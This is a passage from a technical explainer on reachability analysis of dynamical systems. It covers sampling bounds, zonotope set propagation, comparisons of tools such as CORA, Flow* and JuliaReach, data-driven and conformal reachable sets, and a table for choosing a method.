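The proof that fewer samples can fail uses a body with two pointed tips at opposite ends. One initial set is the body without the first tip, and the other is the body without the second. Both systems obey the same equation, and their reachable sets are more than 2r apart, so no estimate can be within r of both. A random start lands in the remaining tip with probability p of about ρκ(2e^(−μT)r/R)^n. With probability (1 − p)^N, none of the N runs starts there, and the endpoints can't be used to tell which set they came from. Any estimate based on them is then wrong for at least one of the two sets. Making this unlikely takes on the order of 1/p samples.

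For uniform sampling, κ = 2^(−n), distances that don't grow, an accuracy of r = R/20 and 95% confidence, the two formulas give:

| State variables | Too few in the worst case, if below | Always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 460 | 84,000 |
| 4 | 184,000 | 954 million |
| 7 | 1.5 billion | 810 trillion |

The theorem proves exponential growth but leaves a wide range for the actual number of simulations. If distances between trajectories grow by a factor of e, both figures for seven variables rise roughly 1,100-fold.

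### Experiments on the sampling bound

Liu and colleagues first tested systems with two state variables. In three rotating systems with μ = 0.5, 0 and −1, the error changed at exponential rates of 0.50, 0.00 and −1.00, respectively. The Lipschitz constant was about 4 for all three, so an error bound based on it would have grown rapidly even for the contracting system.

Contraction also reduced the number of samples needed. Locating, to within 0.03 in 95% of trials, the set reached from a square took about 30,000 samples at T = 0 but about 100 at T = 2.75. With nine small, widely separated squares instead of one, the number fell to 45 as T increased and stayed there for a while, because the sample had to include a start from each square.

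Sharp corners increased the error but didn't change how fast it fell as the number of samples grew. With 100,000 samples, the error for a triangle with a 7.5-degree corner was 1.7 times that for a disc of the same area.

They then simulated robot arms with two, three and four links, which have four, six and eight state variables. They compared random starts with an adaptive scheme that moves half of the starts in directions likely to extend the set of endpoints. The fitted error curves imply that halving the error takes this many times as many samples:

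| State variables | Random starts | Adaptive starts | Theorem's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 16 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 | 64 |
| 8 | 25 | 19 | 256 |

The arms are easier than the worst case, but they still need more simulations as the dimension grows. Adaptive sampling helps less as variables are added. With 3,000 samples, it cut the error by 59% for four variables and by 13% for eight. With 100 samples or fewer, it was slightly worse than random sampling. The error measures only how far reachable states lie outside the convex hull of the endpoints, so it doesn't count unreachable states inside the hull.

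### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't cover methods that are given both the equations and the initial set, or methods whose new samples depend on earlier ones. In its hardest cases, every trajectory follows x' = μ(x − c). Anyone who knows this equation and the initial set can find the exact reachable set without simulation, by scaling the initial set around c by e^(μT).

The theorem also concerns the worst initial set in a family and the task of locating the whole reachable set. A safety proof may need much less. For the braking cars, bounding one combination of positions and speeds is enough.

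A verifier that uses only μ and splits everywhere still needs about (e^(μT)R/r)^n tubes, so using tubes doesn't by itself avoid exponential growth. Splitting selectively, using a separate rate for each region, and replacing balls with ellipsoids all reduce the number of tubes. For a similar number of runs, tubes also give certainty instead of the high probability that random endpoints give. Random endpoints are therefore hard to justify when a proven μ is available, unless tube tools can't run the model.

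### Propagating whole sets through the equations

Set propagation moves the entire initial set forward one time step at a time, so it doesn't need to cover that set with balls. For a linear system x' = Ax, the state after a step of length h is the current state multiplied by the matrix e^(Ah). The tool encloses all states visited during the first step, then multiplies the enclosure by this matrix again for each later step.

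A common choice of shape is the zonotope, the set of all points

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, with every αᵢ between −1 and 1.

Here c is the centre of the zonotope, and the vectors gᵢ are its generators. A box in seven dimensions has 128 corners but only seven generators, so multiplying it by a matrix requires multiplying only the centre and those seven vectors. The distance a zonotope extends from its centre in a given direction is the sum of the absolute values of its generators' components along that direction. For the front car's position after 5 seconds, this sum is 10.5 metres, the same exact figure that the sensitivity matrix gives.

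Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, made this faster by choosing each time step according to the safety condition. Their algorithm tries a long step first. If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe states, it goes back and halves the step, and after four steps without trouble it doubles the step again. All step lengths are the shortest one times a power of two, so squaring the matrix for one length gives the matrix for the next. They compared the algorithm with two that use a fixed step:

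| Model | State variables | Steps, adaptive / fixed | Adaptive (seconds) | Faster fixed-step algorithm (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 200 | 28 / 20,000 | 0.18 | 4.7 |
| Space station | 270 | 1,042 / 33,334 | 0.33 | 2.9 |
| Beam | 384 | 12,501 / 400,000 | 4.4 | 343 |
| MNA1 | 578 | 971 / 50,000 | 2.6 | 123 |

Splitting a ball once in all 578 dimensions would give about 10^174 pieces, so set propagation is clearly the better choice for linear systems of this size. However, the algorithm makes its enclosures only as tight as one safety condition requires, so a new condition needs a new run. If even the shortest step fails, the algorithm reports only that it could not verify the system, which may still be safe. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) addresses this problem by also computing a set that lies inside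 the reachable set. If this inner set touches the unsafe states, this proves the system is unsafe. The method verified all the safe problems in its competition benchmarks and proved the other two unsafe.

Nonlinear systems are harder because no single matrix moves the whole set. Flow*, CORA and JuliaReach approximate the motion and enlarge the set to cover the error. If the approximation is linear, this error grows with the square of the set's width. A wide set therefore gets a large error term, which makes it wider still. The tool can split the set to keep the error small, but then the factor of 2^n returns. In tests reported in *Higher Order Method for Differential Inclusions* (2020), strong nonlinearity made Flow* fail to enclose the set, and CORA had to split it into more and more pieces. The paper also notes that CORA rounds numbers only approximately, so its results were not strictly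 rigorous.

In older comparisons, neither simulation nor set propagation consistently performed better. *Guaranteed Error Bounds on Approximate Model Abstractions through Reachability Analysis* (2018) tested three tools on networks of increasing depth. C2E2, which builds tubes from simulations, timed out beyond depth 3. Flow* ran out of memory beyond depth 4, and CORA could not compute the Jacobian beyond depth 5. *PIRK* (2020) reports times from the 2018 tool competition. On a Van der Pol oscillator with two variables, C2E2 took 38.5 seconds, CORA 2.3 and Flow* 1.5. On the Laub-Loomis molecular network, which has seven variables, C2E2 took 0.12 seconds, CORA 0.82 and Flow* 4.5. The tools ran on different computers, but that is unlikely to explain the reversal.

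### What recent competitions show

The annual ARCH competition shows which tools can currently handle which problems. Its organisers don't rank the tools, because the problems are too varied. In the linear category, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) lists only two participants, CORA and JuliaReach, on eight problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Linear Dynamics* (Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem about a vibrating beam with 200 to 2,000 state variables. The problem is difficult because the beam has very little damping, so errors die out slowly.

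*ARCH-COMP26 Nonlinear Dynamics* (Geretti and colleagues, 2026) lists six tools on seven problems: Ariadne, CORA, DynIbex, JuliaReach, KeYmaera X and PRoTECT. Verse took part in 2023 (Geretti and colleagues, 2023, *ARCH-COMP23 Nonlinear Dynamics*), but Verse, C2E2 and DryVR were all absent in 2025 and 2026. The latest nonlinear competitions therefore don't directly compare these simulation-based tools with the others.

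The closest substitute is a comparison by Verse's own developers, Li and colleagues, on six problems from the competition. Verse solved all six, and it was faster and more precise than CORA and JuliaReach on several nonlinear problems without mode switches, including two coupled Van der Pol oscillators and the molecular network. Tubes therefore seem to work well for smooth nonlinear motion.

### Reachable sets from noisy data

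Without a simulator or the full equations, measurements can still give a set guaranteed to contain the reachable states if one knows the form of the dynamics and a bound on the noise. Suppose a one-variable system follows x(k+1) = a·x(k) + w(k), where a is unknown and the noise w stays between −0.1 and 0.1. If the state goes from 1 to 0.55, a must lie between 0.45 and 0.65. If it later goes from 2 to 0.95, a must lie between 0.425 and 0.525. Together, the measurements put a between 0.45 and 0.525. From any state between 1 and 1.2, the next state therefore lies between 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 and 0.63 + 0.1 = 0.73.

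The second measurement is twice as informative as the first because the state is larger while the noise bound is the same. Xie, Fawzy and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Perturbation Theory*, found the same effect with several variables, where a set of matrices replaces the interval for a. They compared three descriptions of that set on a linear system with five variables:

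- A matrix zonotope, which is a zonotope made of matrices, took 0.0065 seconds for five time steps but gave a loose result.
- A constrained matrix zonotope, which keeps more of the information in the data, gave a tighter result but took 146 seconds.
- Their new description encloses the constrained set in a simpler one. It took 0.0035 seconds, and its result was only slightly larger than that of the constrained version.

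If the computed sets are too loose, the result can be useless. In a test with a system that switches between two linear modes, the true trajectories converged, but the sets computed with the plain matrix zonotope grew without limit. The sets computed with the new description converged.

In *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026), Zhang, Niazi and colleagues extend the approach to polynomial dynamics and to sets with dents or holes. As new data arrive, their method intersects the new set of possible models with the old one, so the result can only get tighter. They call the propagation exact because multiplying the sets adds no further error. The result still accounts for every model that fits the data, so it can be larger than the true reachable set.

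The guarantee holds only if the assumed form and the noise bound are correct. In the one-variable example, a single noise value of 0.2 could exclude the true a, and every later set could then be wrong. These methods work in discrete time, so they also don't bound the state between two measurements.

### Statistical sets and the states they miss

Conformal and scenario methods need neither equations nor a model class, but they bound only how often a new trajectory leaves the set. As with a learned β, 459 independent test runs without a failure give 99% confidence in at least 99% coverage, for any number of state variables. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' result because the missed states can lie any distance from the set.

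The difference grows with dimension. Suppose the final state is uniformly distributed in a cube with sides of length 1. In two dimensions, a set can contain 99% of the square and still leave out every state within 0.056 of a corner. In seven dimensions, it can leave out every state within 0.41 of any of the 128 corners. The missing pieces would fit together into one ball of radius 0.41, which has 1% of the cube's volume. Several variables take extreme values at once near the corners, and a safety violation may well require that combination.

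A statistical set is suitable when an occasional departure from it is acceptable and new initial states come from the same distribution as the samples. If an adversary can choose the initial state, or an unusual situation can produce it, 99% coverage gives little protection.

### Choosing a method

The sizes in this table come from the experiments described here and are not strict limits.

| Access to the system | Dimension | Horizon and divergence | Guarantee wanted | First method to try |
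|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations | up to hundreds of variables | long horizons are feasible | proof | set propagation |
| Nonlinear equations | up to about seven uncertain starting values | long if trajectories converge, short if they separate quickly | proof or counterexample | tubes with rates from the Jacobian |
| Nonlinear equations | too many uncertain values to split | short, with mild nonlinearity | proof | Flow*, CORA or JuliaReach |
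| Noisy data, known model class and noise bound | about five variables | a few time steps | proof under those assumptions | sets of models that fit the data |
| Simulator and a proven μ | two to four variables | slow divergence | missed states are close, with high probability | random endpoints, each widened by r |
| Simulator only | any | any that the simulator can handle | low probability of leaving the set | conformal or scenario set |
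| Simulator only | any | any that the simulator can handle | counterexample, but no proof of safety | falsification |
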